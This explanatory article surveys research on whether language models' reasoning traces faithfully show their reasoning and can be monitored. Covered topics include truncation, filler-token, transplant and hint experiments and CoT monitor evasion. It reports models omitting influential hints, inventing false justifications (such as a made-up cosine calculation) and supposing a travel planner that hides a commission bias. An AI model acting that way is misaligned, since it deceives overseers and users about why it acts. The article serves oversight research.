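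If those intermediate states are unreadable, all 48 revisions form a single path, and the upper bound is 608,016. That is 28.6 times the bound of 21,235 for the comparable Gemma 4 model, which writes in the usual way. If they are readable, the bound falls to 23,571, or 1.1 times. (The higher figure is a worst case, since the model usually stops after 12 to 16 revisions.)

Engels and colleagues looked for evidence that the states are readable. They kept only the eight most likely tokens in each blend, or only those with a probability above 3%, and the model did as well as before on tests of mathematics, coding and science. The more probable tokens were mostly guesses at the final word in that position or nearby. Many of the others in the top eight made little sense, perhaps because the model was already sure of its first choice. These results are good evidence that the model needs little hidden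 content in the blends, at least on those tests.

Even when a model's intermediate states are readable, the reasoning between them can be obscure. Brown-Cohen and colleagues imagine a diffusion model whose draft changes from "The answer is 8" to "The answer is 7". You can see that the model has changed its best guess, but not why.

Two ways have been proposed to decide whether a point is readable. One is to test whether people can answer questions about the model's reasoning from that point alone. The other is to ask what training optimized the point for. Points that training shaped to imitate human writing are likely to be readable, but this becomes less certain the more training rewards other things, such as correct answers.

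Sheffield and colleagues, most of them at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, turn the question about training into a fixed rule. They count a point as readable if it meets three conditions. The model must have first learned to produce human-understandable material there, such as text, code or images. It must still produce only tokens whose meanings come from that training, and developers must not have retrained it to treat the tokens as some other kind of data. They call the resulting measure NLS depth, for "natural-language-rooted node-separated".

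Under this rule, developers can work out a model's depth before they train it, but the measure doesn't depend on whether anyone can read the trace. If reinforcement learning gradually turns a model's reasoning into gibberish, its NLS depth stays the same. Giving a model newly invented tokens to think in raises its NLS depth sharply, even if somebody later learns to decipher them. A low NLS depth therefore means that long reasoning has to pass through tokens that started out as human language, but you still have to check whether they remain understandable.

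Brown-Cohen and colleagues would count blends of likely tokens as readable if training hasn't changed, but Sheffield and colleagues would not, because such blends never occurred in the model's original training. Sheffield and colleagues also classify DiffusionGemma as a high-depth model. They value the work on decoding its states, but they doubt that such methods can fully replace a written trace and expect the methods to become less effective as models grow.

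By this measure, the depth of standard transformers has grown slowly. No open-weight model that reasons in text exceeds a depth of 17,000, and if current scaling trends continue, depth would double only every three or four years. Switching to latent reasoning could increase it a thousandfold at once. Disputes over a factor of two hardly matter for detecting a change that large.

### Upper bounds and real abilities

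Finding the shallowest circuit for a large network is practically impossible, so researchers construct one circuit and report its depth. This depth is an upper bound, and the true depth may be much lower. Sheffield and colleagues report a depth of 1,954 for Gemma 3 1B, less than half the earlier figure of 4,490. They allow a gate to apply any function to two 32-bit numbers, and their circuit does more of the work in parallel. An upper bound helps establish what a model can't do without visible reasoning, but it is unreliable for comparing models because one model's bound may be looser than another's.

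It is unclear whether mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, are shallower than standard models, which use all of them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that they probably are. Their software, which calculates bounds on depth automatically, gave 4,096 for a mixture-of-experts model and 11,268 for Gemma 3 12B, a standard model. But the mixture-of-experts model also had fewer layers (28 against 48), and its bound assumed a text of 512 tokens rather than 128,000. When Engels and colleagues applied the same software to the Gemma 4 family, the mixture-of-experts model had a higher bound (21,235) than the larger standard model (13,750).

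Depth can also come from steps that have nothing to do with reasoning. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, repeatedly normalizes a small set of numbers in every layer. These loops add about 12,200 to the depth of one path through the network, although each handles only 16 numbers and uses no learned parameters. Sheffield and colleagues consider this model's high figure a flaw in their definition. They advise developers who keep their designs secret to report depth as a multiple of a public model's, with both calculated the same way.

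Skill also depends on training, which may not teach a network to use all the depth it has. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has said that the depth of GPT-6 Astra is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Yet when MBaert gave both models long chains of arithmetic to do without writing out the steps, Astra managed chains about seven times as long. Some of that lead came from statistical shortcuts, but Astra stayed well ahead on versions of the test that blocked the most obvious ones. It is also unclear whether Pachocki meant the depth for one token or for a whole text, which would matter if the model shared its cache between loops.

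The largest problem for an overseer is that a model can need the text to complete a task and still leave incriminating reasoning out of it. Suppose a model plans a long trip for you and favours hotels that pay its developer a commission. Finding a good route through twelve cities may take more steps than a forward pass allows, so some intermediate results have to appear in the trace. Preferring one hotel to another takes so few steps that the model can do it inside a forward pass, and the trace might contain only sensible remarks about distances and prices. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that even on hard tasks, the visible reasoning could be harmless while the incriminating part is hidden.

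## Tests of whether the model uses what it wrote

A direct test of whether a model uses its reasoning text is to change the text, keep everything else the same and see whether the answer changes. In the cafeteria problem, the model wrote that 23 - 20 = 3 before it added 6. If an experimenter changes the 3 to a 5 and the model then answers 11, it took the number from the text. If it still answers 9, it may have ignored the text and worked from the question, or it may have read the 5, noticed the mistake and corrected it. A changed answer is therefore stronger evidence that the model uses the text than an unchanged answer is that it doesn't.

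Experimenters have cut traces short, replaced them with dots, exchanged them for reasoning about other situations, and made models write single steps again.

### Cutting traces short and adding mistakes

Lanham, Chen and colleagues ran the best-known early tests in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023). Their main model had 175 billion parameters and wrote only about four sentences of reasoning per question. They cut the reasoning off after each sentence in turn and asked the model for an answer. On algebra word problems, the model's answer with its full reasoning differed from its answer with none more than 60% of the time. On three sets of school science questions, the two answers differed less than 10% of the time.

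They also had a second model insert a mistake into one sentence of a trace, then let the first model continue from there. In one problem, 30% of a fictional population own a television, and 24% of those owners have at least four. The model had originally multiplied the two figures correctly to get 7.2%. When the second model changed 24% to 20% in the trace, the first model calculated 6%, which wasn't among the options, and settled on 4.67%. The question still contained the correct figure, but the model used the wrong one from the text presented as its own reasoning.

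A model can evidently use its written reasoning without scoring better because of it. Pan and colleagues report that written reasoning raises scores mainly in mathematics and symbolic logic, and does little for questions that depend on knowledge. But Lanham and colleagues found only a weak link between how much reasoning improves a model's score on a task and how much the model's answers depend on the text. On logic questions from a Chinese civil service exam, reasoning raised accuracy by just one percentage point, yet the model's answers depended on the text more than they did on any other task except algebra.

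Model size also affected how much models relied on the text. On seven of the eight tasks, a 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer after reasoning more often than the 175-billion-parameter model did. On addition problems, models relied on the text less as they got larger and as the sums got easier. The smallest models gained little from reasoning on the main tasks, probably because they weren't good enough at it. These results suggest that reliance depends on how hard a task is for the model, and that it can disappear as models improve.

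### What happened to the filler result

Longer text also gives a model more forward passes before it answers, which might help regardless of the text's content. To test this, Lanham and colleagues replaced the reasoning with rows of dots. Accuracy didn't improve on any task and fell slightly on some. They concluded that extra computation alone did not explain the benefit of reasoning. That was a fair conclusion about their model, but it doesn't hold for all later models.

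Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024), in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, showed that a transformer can learn to use dots placed before its answer. They trained a tiny model (34 million parameters) to decide whether any three items in a list add up to zero when the digits in each position are added separately and only the last digit of each sum is kept. The pairs of digits 10, 73 and 27 qualify because 1 + 7 + 2 and 0 + 3 + 7 both end in zero. With the dots, the model solved every problem. Without them, it did much worse on longer lists, even after five times as much training.

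The model learned to use dots only when its training data included written solutions whose steps could all run at the same time. It didn't learn this from solutions in which later steps depended on earlier ones. This fits the theory about layers, because dots let the network do more computation in parallel but don't lengthen the chain of steps it can run.

Larger models have since begun to benefit from filler without any such training. Redwood Research's *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens* reports that Claude Opus 4.5 solved 51% of a set of competition mathematics problems when it had to answer immediately after filler such as "1 2 3", and 45% without filler. Models released before 2024 showed no such gain. Redwood Research also found that filler greatly improved the most capable models' answers to questions that chain several facts together.

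In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) looked at what happens inside two large open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, when they are given problems such as finding 3b - 79 when a = 51 and b = 2a - 21. With filler after the question, accuracy on such systems of equations rose from 31% to 61% for DeepSeek V3 and from 18% to 36% for Kimi K2. Filler before the question didn't help.

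They could also read intermediate results, such as the value of b, from the activations at the dots. To test whether the model used these activations, they replaced the dots' entries in the key-value cache with entries from a similar problem that had a different answer. The swap changed the model's output in 35% of cases. The model gave the other problem's answer in only 6% of cases, but that answer typically rose from 236th to 15th place among the possible next tokens. The dots were the same in both problems, so only the activations stored with them could have caused these changes.

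Filler is therefore a useful but not neutral comparison. A model that does as well with dots as with its own reasoning probably doesn't need the words. If its own reasoning helps far more, the words matter, or at least the computation used to choose them does.

### An agent that has to keep track of locks

The questions in these tests stay the same while the model reasons. An agent, a model that carries out a task through a series of actions, often faces a situation that changes. It might then use its earlier reasoning as a memory, or it might no longer need that reasoning once it has acted.

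Mouseli and Moayedi (2026) separated these two possibilities in *Computation, Not Memory*. Their agent manages three log files and a report. It must move every unlocked log file to an archive, never touch a locked file, and leave the report locked at the end. The opening message lists which files are locked. After the agent's second, fourth and sixth commands, a background job switches the lock on one file and announces which file, but not whether it is now locked. If beta.log starts locked and the job switches it twice, it is locked again. The agent's context contains every announcement and command so far, so the agent can always work out which files are locked.

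The agent ran on one of two small open models, Qwen3-8B or Qwen3.5-9B. Both can work with or without written reasoning, so the parameters could stay the same across the comparison. Mouseli and Moayedi varied whether the agent reasoned before each command and, separately, whether its earlier reasoning stayed in the context. They counted how many times it broke the rule by trying to move or delete a locked file.

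| Model and length of task | No reasoning | Fresh reasoning, earlier reasoning removed | Fresh reasoning, earlier reasoning kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, 8 turns | 22.8% | 1.9% | 1.4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, 8 turns | 15.2% | 4.8% | 3.4% |
| Qwen3-8B, 16 turns | 28.5% | 4.6% | 1.7% |

Nearly all the improvement came from fresh reasoning. For Qwen3-8B, also keeping the earlier reasoning lowered the violation rate by another 0.5 percentage points in the short task, which could easily be chance, and by 2.8 points in the longer task, which had seven switches instead of three. With fresh reasoning alone, Qwen3-8B completed 76% of the short tasks, up from 44% without reasoning, so it wasn't avoiding violations by doing nothing.

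Reasoning reduced violations in Qwen3 models of every size from 0.6 billion to 14 billion parameters, by 26 points in the smallest model and about 12 in the largest. The estimate for the smallest model is imprecise because it rarely tried to move a file.

Old reasoning helped more when the agent couldn't reason afresh. Across 400 saved decisions, keeping the old reasoning cut violations from 21 to 5 for Qwen3-8B and from 39 to 5 for Qwen3.5-9B. But this was partly because the agent moved fewer files. Qwen3.5-9B made 24 permitted moves of log files when it had only old reasoning, compared with 67 when it had only fresh reasoning.

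### Why old notes go stale

An agent's note can be true when written but false after the next announcement. For each model, Mouseli and Moayedi picked 75 situations in which the agent's notes correctly described a file as unlocked. They compared what the agent did when nothing further happened with what it did when an announced switch locked the file.

With notes but no fresh reasoning, Qwen3-8B moved the file in 36 of the 75 cases when nothing had happened and in 31 when the file had just become locked, so the lock hardly changed its behavior. Without the notes, it moved the newly locked file in only 10 cases, so the notes had made this mistake more common. Qwen3.5-9B, with notes but no fresh reasoning, moved the newly locked file in 17 cases.

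Fresh reasoning made both models respond to the switch. Qwen3.5-9B went from 40 moves to 1, and often checked the lock first. Qwen3-8B went from 52 to 21. In all 21 mistakes, the background job had already switched the same file earlier, and the model had lost track. In eleven of these traces, the model wrote that the file had been switched "again" but still concluded that it was unlocked. In a repeat of the experiment, numbering the announcements halved these errors, from 26 to 13.

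These results come from a small, artificial task in which the record of events was always complete. An agent working from a memory file days later may no longer have that record, so its notes could matter much more. The notes would still become outdated in the same way, and fresh reasoning could correct them only if the agent had other evidence of what had changed.

### What the reasoning has to contain

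If fresh reasoning helps by working out which files are locked, a correct list of locks should help just as much. Mouseli and Moayedi tested this on 400 saved decisions. Without reasoning, 49% of Qwen3-8B's attempts to move or delete a file broke the rule. The figure was 47% when they inserted as many dots as the model's own reasoning had tokens, 32% when they inserted an accurate table of every file's lock and location, and 6% with the model's own reasoning. For Qwen3.5-9B, the figures were 40%, 40%, 16% and 4%, in the same order.

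The table also made Qwen3-8B check locks far less often and move files far more often, so its total violations rose from 21 to 32. The model often moved files that the table listed as locked.

The model's main difficulty seems to have been applying the rule, not a lack of information. In the original runs without reasoning, 106 of Qwen3-8B's 112 violations on log files involved a file whose last stated value was "locked" and whose lock had not switched since. When asked directly about locks like these, the model almost always gave the right answer. Fresh reasoning in this task therefore seems both to update the agent's view of the locks and to connect that view to what the agent is allowed to do.

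### Acting on reasoning from a different history

The strongest evidence that the agent uses its text comes from swapping reasoning between histories. Mouseli and Moayedi made pairs of histories that differed only in whether the opening message listed one log file as locked or unlocked. They had the model write reasoning for each version, then inserted the reasoning from the unlocked version into the locked version.

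With its own reasoning, Qwen3-8B never moved the locked file. With the transplanted reasoning, it moved the file in 43 of 114 pairs when its context still listed the file as locked, and in 45 when the file really was unlocked. Qwen3.5-9B moved the file in 41 of 104 pairs in both cases. Changing the history had little effect once the reasoning was held constant. The agent resembles Otto's twin, whose notebook has the wrong address, except that the agent's context also contains the correct information.

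Qwen3-8B also followed transplanted reasoning when it had to work out the lock from an announced switch. It moved the locked file in 39 of 122 pairs, compared with 4 when it used its own reasoning. Qwen3.5-9B did not show this effect because its own reasoning had made it cautious in these cases, so it rarely moved the file whichever trace it received.

In a further test, Mouseli and Moayedi changed only the explicit statements about the lock, for example from "locked" to "unlocked". Only one pair showed a change in whether the agent moved the file. One edited trace described alpha.log as "unlocked (don't touch)", and the agent did not move the file. The agent's action seems to depend more on the plan in the trace than on the facts behind it. Correcting a false statement in a finished trace might therefore not change what the agent does.

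### Answers that form before the reasoning

In the lock task, the agent has to work something out at each step. On an easier question, the network may already have an answer before it writes any reasoning. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) looked for such early answers in five small non-reasoning models. One task was to decide whether a sentence contains an anachronism, such as a soldier at Iwo Jima speaking into an iPhone.

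They recorded the activations at the colon that ends "Let's think step by step:", just before the reasoning starts. Using 500 examples per task, they took the average activations for questions the model went on to answer "yes" and subtracted the average for those it answered "no". This gave them a direction, and they scored new questions by how closely their activations pointed that way. They measured success as the chance that a random "yes" case scores higher than a random "no" case, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

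For anachronisms and questions about acceptable behaviour, this figure was at least 0.98 in every model. For sports questions it ranged from 0.81 to 0.96, and for logical deduction from 0.69 to 0.88. Written reasoning also tended to help most with deduction, raising the accuracy of Gemma 2 9B, for example, from 65% to 90%. The models had apparently reached their answers to the easy questions before writing any reasoning, and did more of the deduction in the written text.

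An answer can be predictable from activations that the model doesn't use, so Cox and colleagues pushed the activations along the "yes" or "no" direction while the model wrote. This often reversed the answer, and more often than equally large pushes in random directions did. Sometimes the text changed to support the new answer. One model wrote that the footballer Lionel Messi is a basketball player, and so judged a sentence about him plausible. In other cases the text stayed sensible and only the conclusion changed. One model correctly wrote that limes were the cheapest fruit on a stall, then rejected the statement that limes were the cheapest.

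In the lime example, the experimenters kept intervening while the model wrote its final answer, so they may have forced that last word. The example is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that the model can reach an answer without using the text it wrote.

Other results from Cox and colleagues also show that a model's early answer isn't necessarily final. When they replaced the reasoning with dots, answers changed at most 20% of the time for 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task. When they inserted reasoning that pointed to the wrong answer, answers on the anachronism task changed between 52% and 78% of the time. On that task, Gemma 2 9B changed its answer 2% of the time with dots and 70% of the time with the misleading reasoning. It didn't need its reasoning to answer these questions, but its answer usually changed when the text pointed to a different one. A model that could have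 answered without its trace may therefore still be influenced by it.

Reasoning models may differ. In GPT-OSS 20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, early activations predicted the answer much less well on every task except anachronisms, and pushing them had almost no effect on any task. Cox and colleagues suspect that reinforcement learning leads such models to make more of their decisions in the text. That would fit the lock experiments, but the evidence comes from one model, and this method of pushing activations may not work on it.

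Li, Damianou and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Faithful Reasoning in Language Models*, found both patterns within a single reasoning model, Qwen3-4B. They asked the model to judge whether requests for music playlists were harmful and inserted a flawed step halfway through its reasoning. The step's effect on activations related to harm soon faded in easy cases but lasted for many more steps in hard ones. They had defined the hard cases as those in which flawed steps damaged the model's judgments, so the activations aren't entirely separate evidence. Still, the activations suggest that the model kept working with the flawed step and didn't just copy a wrong conclusion at the end.

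### Rewriting one step at a time

A model might never have written the mistakes that researchers insert into its reasoning. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, avoided this problem by letting the model write the alternatives. They picked a sentence in a trace and generated 100 continuations from just before it and 100 from just after it. To measure how much the sentence mattered, they kept only the continuations in the first set that began with a sentence of clearly different meaning, and compared their final answers with those in the second set.

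One problem was to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model first arrived at 20 by counting four binary digits for each base-16 digit. But the leading 6 is 110 in binary, not 0110, so the right answer is 19. The thirteenth sentence of the model's reasoning was a plan to convert the number to decimal and continue from there, which led to 419,430 and then to 19. Continuations that included this sentence reached the right answer much more often than those without it.

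Cutting the trace short would have missed this, because a model stopped right after the thirteenth sentence hasn't done the conversion yet and still gets the problem wrong. The decision would seem to have no effect, and the correct answer would be attributed entirely to the later calculations. Across the 20 traces that Bogdan and colleagues studied, this method made calculations look most important. Resampling instead gave more weight to sentences that set out a plan or expressed doubt about earlier work. Once the model had chosen a plan, it would usually have done the same calculations anyway.

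This is a reason to distrust the early truncation tests on long traces, though they were less misleading for traces of four sentences. It also agrees with the lock experiments, where the agent followed the plan but barely responded to edits to single facts.

The resampling study used only ten mathematics problems and a 14-billion-parameter model. The model solved each problem between 25% and 75% of the time, so its answers had plenty of room to change. A sentence can also score low because the model would have reached the same point another way or corrected itself later, so the model may still need a calculation that scores low.

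### How far the results reach

The swap shows that the text can cause the action, but not that the model makes its decision in the text. Suppose the network settles on moving a file before it writes anything, writes a plan to match, and then follows the plan. Replacing the plan would still change the action, even though the decision came before the reasoning. Ruling this out requires evidence that the decision wasn't already there. There is some evidence of this for Qwen3-8B, which tended to act on outdated locks without reasoning but mostly acted on the current ones with it, so writing the trace must have added something.

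An unchanged answer is even harder to interpret. A long trace may contain the same result several times, so deleting one copy makes no difference. Lanham and colleagues also pointed out that nobody had an independent record of their model's reasoning to check the trace against. Researchers can now get part of such a record by reading activations, but only for simple tasks with known intermediate results.

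The evidence that models use their written reasoning is best for tasks that are hard for the model, especially those with many dependent steps or a changing situation. Most of this evidence comes from open models with fewer than 20 billion parameters. The strongest current models can do far more without writing, and GPT-6 Astra would probably need no written reasoning to keep track of four locks. Results from small models can't show whether it uses its text on problems near the limit of its ability.

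All these tests also start from the written trace. Experimenters can delete or reverse a sentence in it, but they have nothing to edit if something influenced the answer without being written down. To find such influences, they have to change the question instead, for example by adding a hint and checking whether the model mentions it.

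## What reasoning traces leave out

Besides changing the question, researchers can look for unwritten influences inside the network. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, reached particular answers. In some cases they could compare what the network did with what the model wrote about it.

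### A sum and its explanation

When the model added 36 and 59, it used two paths at once. One path estimated the total by adding a number near 36 to a number near 60, which gave something near 92. The other used only the last digits, since a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. The model answered 95, the only number close to 92 that ends in 5.

Lindsey and colleagues then asked the model how it had reached its answer. The reply was that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1 and added the tens, which is the method taught in school. But the network had used the same two paths as before. The explanation is right that the network combined the 6 and the 9, but it replaces the rough total with a carried 1.

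Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to training. The model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training text, but it learned to do them separately, as training adjusted its parameters until its answers were correct. It can therefore have a skill without being able to describe how the skill works.

The model gave this explanation on request, after it had answered, so the explanation is only a report and played no part in producing the answer. A reasoning trace might be more accurate because it comes before the answer. If the model had first written that 6 + 9 = 15 and that it was carrying the 1, later forward passes could have used those numbers, and the model might really have followed the school method.

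### Working backwards from a suggested answer

Lindsey and colleagues also found a mismatch in reasoning that came before an answer. The model had to find the cosine of 23,423 and multiply it by 5, and the user said they had worked it out by hand and got 4. The model can't calculate that cosine directly, but it wrote that the cosine was 0.8, which gives 4 when multiplied by 5.

The network computed the 0.8 by dividing the user's suggested 4 by 5. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the activations that represented the 4 or the 5, the model became less likely to write 0.8. When they changed the user's suggestion, the model wrote reasoning that led to the new number. On a similar problem with the square root of 0.64, which the network can calculate, the model got the right root whatever the user suggested.

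The written 0.8 is part of the model's reasoning, because the next step multiplies it by 5. But the model also falsely reports that it got 0.8 by calculating a cosine. A reader who saw only the trace would see an ordinary calculation in the usual order.

These cases are hand-picked. Lindsey and colleagues trace a mechanism by replacing parts of the network with a simpler approximation, and they say this gives them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try. Even in the cosine example, they could not explain why the network attended to the user's answer. Researchers need a simpler method to study omissions across hundreds of questions.

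### Hints that change the answer

The simpler method uses only the model's inputs and outputs. Researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a different option. If the model switches to that option, the hint probably influenced it, and the researchers check whether the model mentioned the hint in its trace.

Turpin, Michael and colleagues introduced this design in 2023 in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. According to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), they attributed an answer to a supposed expert or arranged worked examples so that the correct answers followed a pattern. The models changed their answers accordingly but never mentioned these influences in their reasoning.

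Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic applied the design to reasoning models in 2025, in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They used six types of hint. In some, the user offered an opinion or the answer appeared in data attached to the question. In another, described in the article *Reasoning for No Reason*, the prompt included a statement that the model had gained unauthorized access to the system, followed by the answer. When a model chose the hinted option, the researchers used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to judge whether the trace referred to the hint.

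Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of the cases where it used it, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Traces that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so brevity doesn't seem to explain the omissions.

Chen and colleagues also rewarded models during training for choosing wrong answers that the hints pointed to. The Brazilian magazine Exame (2026) reports that the models often made up false justifications for these answers instead of mentioning the shortcut. According to Young, they mentioned the shortcut less than 2% of the time. A reader may still learn something true from a trace that leaves out a hint, but an invented reason gives the reader a false belief about the answer.

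### Why the rates differ so much

Other experiments have produced very different rates from the 25% and 39% that are often quoted as if they were fixed properties of the two models. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 and Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, found that DeepSeek R1 described the influence of a hint, such as a Stanford professor's opinion, in 59% of cases, compared with 7% for DeepSeek's model without reasoning training. Cornish and Rogers, in *Examining the Faithfulness of Deepseek R1's Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, tested R1 on 445 logic puzzles. It acknowledged a strong harmful hint 94.6% of the time and helpful hints less than 2% of the time.

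Young tested all six types of hint on 12 open reasoning models. When a hint influenced an answer, the models acknowledged it between 39.7% and 89.9% of the time, depending on the model. Across all the models, the rate was 53.9% for hints that presented the answer as the user's opinion and 35.5% for hints that relied on the model's tendency to stay consistent with an earlier answer. A model's developer and training method predicted its rate better than its size did.

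Some of the variation comes from how researchers decide what counts as a mention. Young notes that three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. For hints based on the user's opinion, some of the classifiers agreed with each other only slightly more often than they would by chance.

A reader usually learns even less from the final answer than from the trace. Young searched for keywords related to the hints and found them in about 87.5% of the traces but only 28.6% of the answers. An answer is normally much shorter than a trace and omits most of its content, so these numbers don't establish Young's suggestion that the models recognize the hint's influence and systematically suppress it in their answers.

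### Influence without a mention

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object to treating a trace as unfaithful whenever it omits a hint. A network processes many influences in parallel, while a trace is a single sequence of words, so it has to leave something out. They call this incompleteness and argue that the hint test can't distinguish it from misrepresentation of the reasoning.

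They also argue that a hint can work through the written reasoning without appearing in it. Suppose a question asks which of four animals is best adapted to the desert, and the prompt adds that a professor favours the fox. The model might write at length about how large ears help a desert fox lose heat, say little about the camel, and choose the fox. The hint would then have influenced the answer through the sentences about ears, even though the model never mentions the professor.

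To test for this, Zaman and Srivastava separated two routes by which a hint can affect an answer. Let x be the question and x_h the same question with the hint. The model writes the trace c for the first and c_h for the second. If p is the probability that the model then gives the hinted answer, the two effects are

direct effect = p(x_h, c) − p(x, c)

indirect effect = p(x, c_h) − p(x, c)

averaged over many questions. For the direct effect, they add the hint to the question but keep the trace that the model wrote without it. For the indirect effect, they remove the hint but keep the trace that the model wrote under its influence. If the model had merely justified an answer it had already chosen, the trace should make little difference by itself.

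With the professor hint, traces that didn't mention the professor still had an indirect effect in all three small models and on all three sets of questions, and it was often about as large as the direct effect. Part of the indirect effect came from the traces making the other options less likely, as in the camel example. The direct effect was usually larger when the hint was an answer in the question's metadata, while the indirect effect was usually larger when black squares marked the right answer in earlier examples.

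The results for two bigger models were less uniform. In Qwen-3-32B, a reasoning model, traces written under the metadata hint made the hinted answer less likely.

The experiment shows that a trace can carry a hint's influence, but the trace may not mention the hint. The paragraph about the fox's ears omits the professor, so it is not fully faithful, even if every sentence in it is true and the model relied on every one. It is still a better report than the invented cosine, because a reader can check whether large ears help and whether the model treated the camel fairly.

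Zaman and Srivastava also sampled many traces for each question and calculated the chance that at least one of k traces mentioned the hint. For Gemma-3-4B and the professor hint, this chance reached almost 90% with 16 traces. They take the increase with k as a sign that the models often leave the hint out only because a single trace is selective.

However, a model that mentions a hint in only one trace out of ten has about an 81% chance of mentioning it at least once in 16 traces, which is little help to an overseer who has only the one trace that led to an action. Extra attempts barely helped the small models with the black squares and the metadata. Zaman and Srivastava's automated judge was also poor at recognizing mentions. Only 36% of the traces it flagged contained one, and it found just 31% of the traces that did. They repeated two of their other tests on traces that contained none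 of the hint's words and reached the same conclusions.

A model may leave a hint out of its reasoning trace simply because mentioning it wouldn't help. The forum post *Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning* suggests that statements in a trace mostly help in reaching the answer, and naming the source of a bias may not. Similarly, a person solving a problem at a whiteboard would have no reason to write down where a hunch came from. *Thought Branches* (2025) suggests another possible reason, which is that a hint acts as a slight bias that builds up over many sentences. In that case, the model may not decide to follow the hint at any single moment, so it may have no such decision to report.

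### The defence from necessity

Emmons, Jenner and colleagues offered another defence of reasoning traces in *When Chain of Thought Is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025). They accepted that models leave things out, but argued that this happens mainly when the models don't need the trace. If a hint gives away the answer, the model has nothing to work out, so its trace may only justify a choice it has already made. But the limited depth of a forward pass can force a model to do a long computation in text, and that computation should then be visible.

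A model can follow a hint that the answer is D without writing anything about it. If the hint is instead a long calculation whose result points to D, then to follow it the model probably has to write out the calculation, where a monitor can see it.

Emmons and colleagues tested this idea at Google DeepMind. *What's your AI thinking?* (Tekofsky, 2025) reports that their monitor generally caught bad behaviour when the model needed its trace to carry out that behaviour. Models got past the monitor only with a lot of help, such as human-written evasion strategies.

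The original result relied on one complex hint and one family of models. *CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks*, a later replication, found the same general pattern in 11 models. It also found that whether a trace is necessary depends on the model and the task, and that models sometimes mention a hint even when they could hide it. The models that followed hints most often weren't necessarily the ones that concealed them most. For example, GPT-5.5 concealed hints more than any other model tested but was only moderately likely to follow them.

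These experiments support the defence when the hidden influence is itself hard to process. But a trace can be necessary for one part of a task while the influence an overseer cares about enters through another. Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues test this possibility in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*.

### Four levels of necessity

One proposal replaces the simple division into necessary and unnecessary traces with four levels. In its example, a model diagnoses a patient from symptoms, laboratory results and personal details, and a monitor tries to tell from the trace whether the patient's age influenced the diagnosis.

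- **Level 0.** The model may not need the trace at all. The case might be so easy that the network reaches the diagnosis before writing anything.
- **Level 1.** The model needs the trace to reach the diagnosis, but perhaps not to take age into account. It might have to convert laboratory values into familiar units first, and then factor in the patient's age in a single forward pass at the end.
- **Level 2.** The model needs the trace to take age into account, because the influence can't be separated from the rest of the reasoning. Age might slightly bias many steps that are mainly about something else.
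- **Level 3.m.** The model needs at least m forward passes in a row that are devoted mainly to age.

A case that meets one level's conditions also meets those of the levels below it. The level depends on what the monitor is looking for, so the same trace can be at Level 3.m for the laboratory values and Level 1 for age.

The travel planner that favours hotels paying its developer a commission needs its trace to plan the route. If it applies the preference for those hotels in one step at the end, the preference is at Level 1. If the commission makes those hotels seem slightly better in every comparison, the preference is at Level 2. The preference reaches Level 3.m only if the model has to work out at length which hotels pay a commission, perhaps from many contracts.

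### How often a trace should mention an influence

To say that a model leaves out an influence too often, you need to know how often the influence was present. Bürger and colleagues estimate this by removing one piece of information from the question and running the model many times with and without it. They call such a piece of information an attribute. They use two probabilities, both for a model that writes a trace:

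- p11 is the probability of the target answer, such as the correct diagnosis, when the attribute is in the question.
- p01 is the probability of the same answer when the attribute is missing.

The share of target answers that the attribute must have influenced is at least

R = (p11 − p01) / p11

and R counts as zero if the attribute makes the answer less likely. Epidemiologists use the same quantity, the excess fraction, to estimate how many cases of a disease would not have occurred without some exposure.

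Bürger and colleagues then measure the mention rate, which is the share of target answers whose traces describe the attribute as playing a part in the reasoning. The monitorability score is

score = min(1, mention rate / R)

A score below 1 means that the model reports the influence less often than the influence must have occurred.

Suppose a model diagnoses the same patient 1,000 times with the patient's sex in the question and 1,000 times without it. It gets 600 diagnoses right with it and 450 right without it, so p11 is 0.60, p01 is 0.45, and R is 0.15 / 0.60 = 0.25. This means sex must have influenced at least 150 of the 600 correct diagnoses. If the model uses the patient's sex in its written reasoning for only 30 of those 600, the mention rate is 0.05 and the score is 0.05 / 0.25 = 0.2. It would need to do so for at least 150 to score 1.

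R is a minimum because the model may use an attribute even when it could reach the same diagnosis without it. For example, it might have used the patient's sex in all 600 correct diagnoses, but used other evidence when that information was missing. The true share would then be 100%, but R would still be 25%.

The score also gives no information about any single trace. Models sample tokens at random, and even a small change to the question that is irrelevant to the answer can change the text that follows. If one diagnosis changes when the patient's sex is removed from the question, that could be chance, so the method needs many traces.

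To establish Level 1, Bürger and colleagues also have the model answer without a trace. They count a trace as necessary if the model then gives the target answer with a probability below 1%. If the model almost never gives the answer without a trace, the trace can't merely be a justification of an answer it had before writing.

### Thyroid diagnoses

The tasks had to be hard to do without a trace and have too many possible answers for lucky guesses. In one, the model assigned patients to one of ten thyroid conditions from 22 attributes. In another, it chose between 48 illnesses from an interview, and in a third it guessed an athlete's Olympic sport from details such as height and weight. The main results are for Qwen3-8B.

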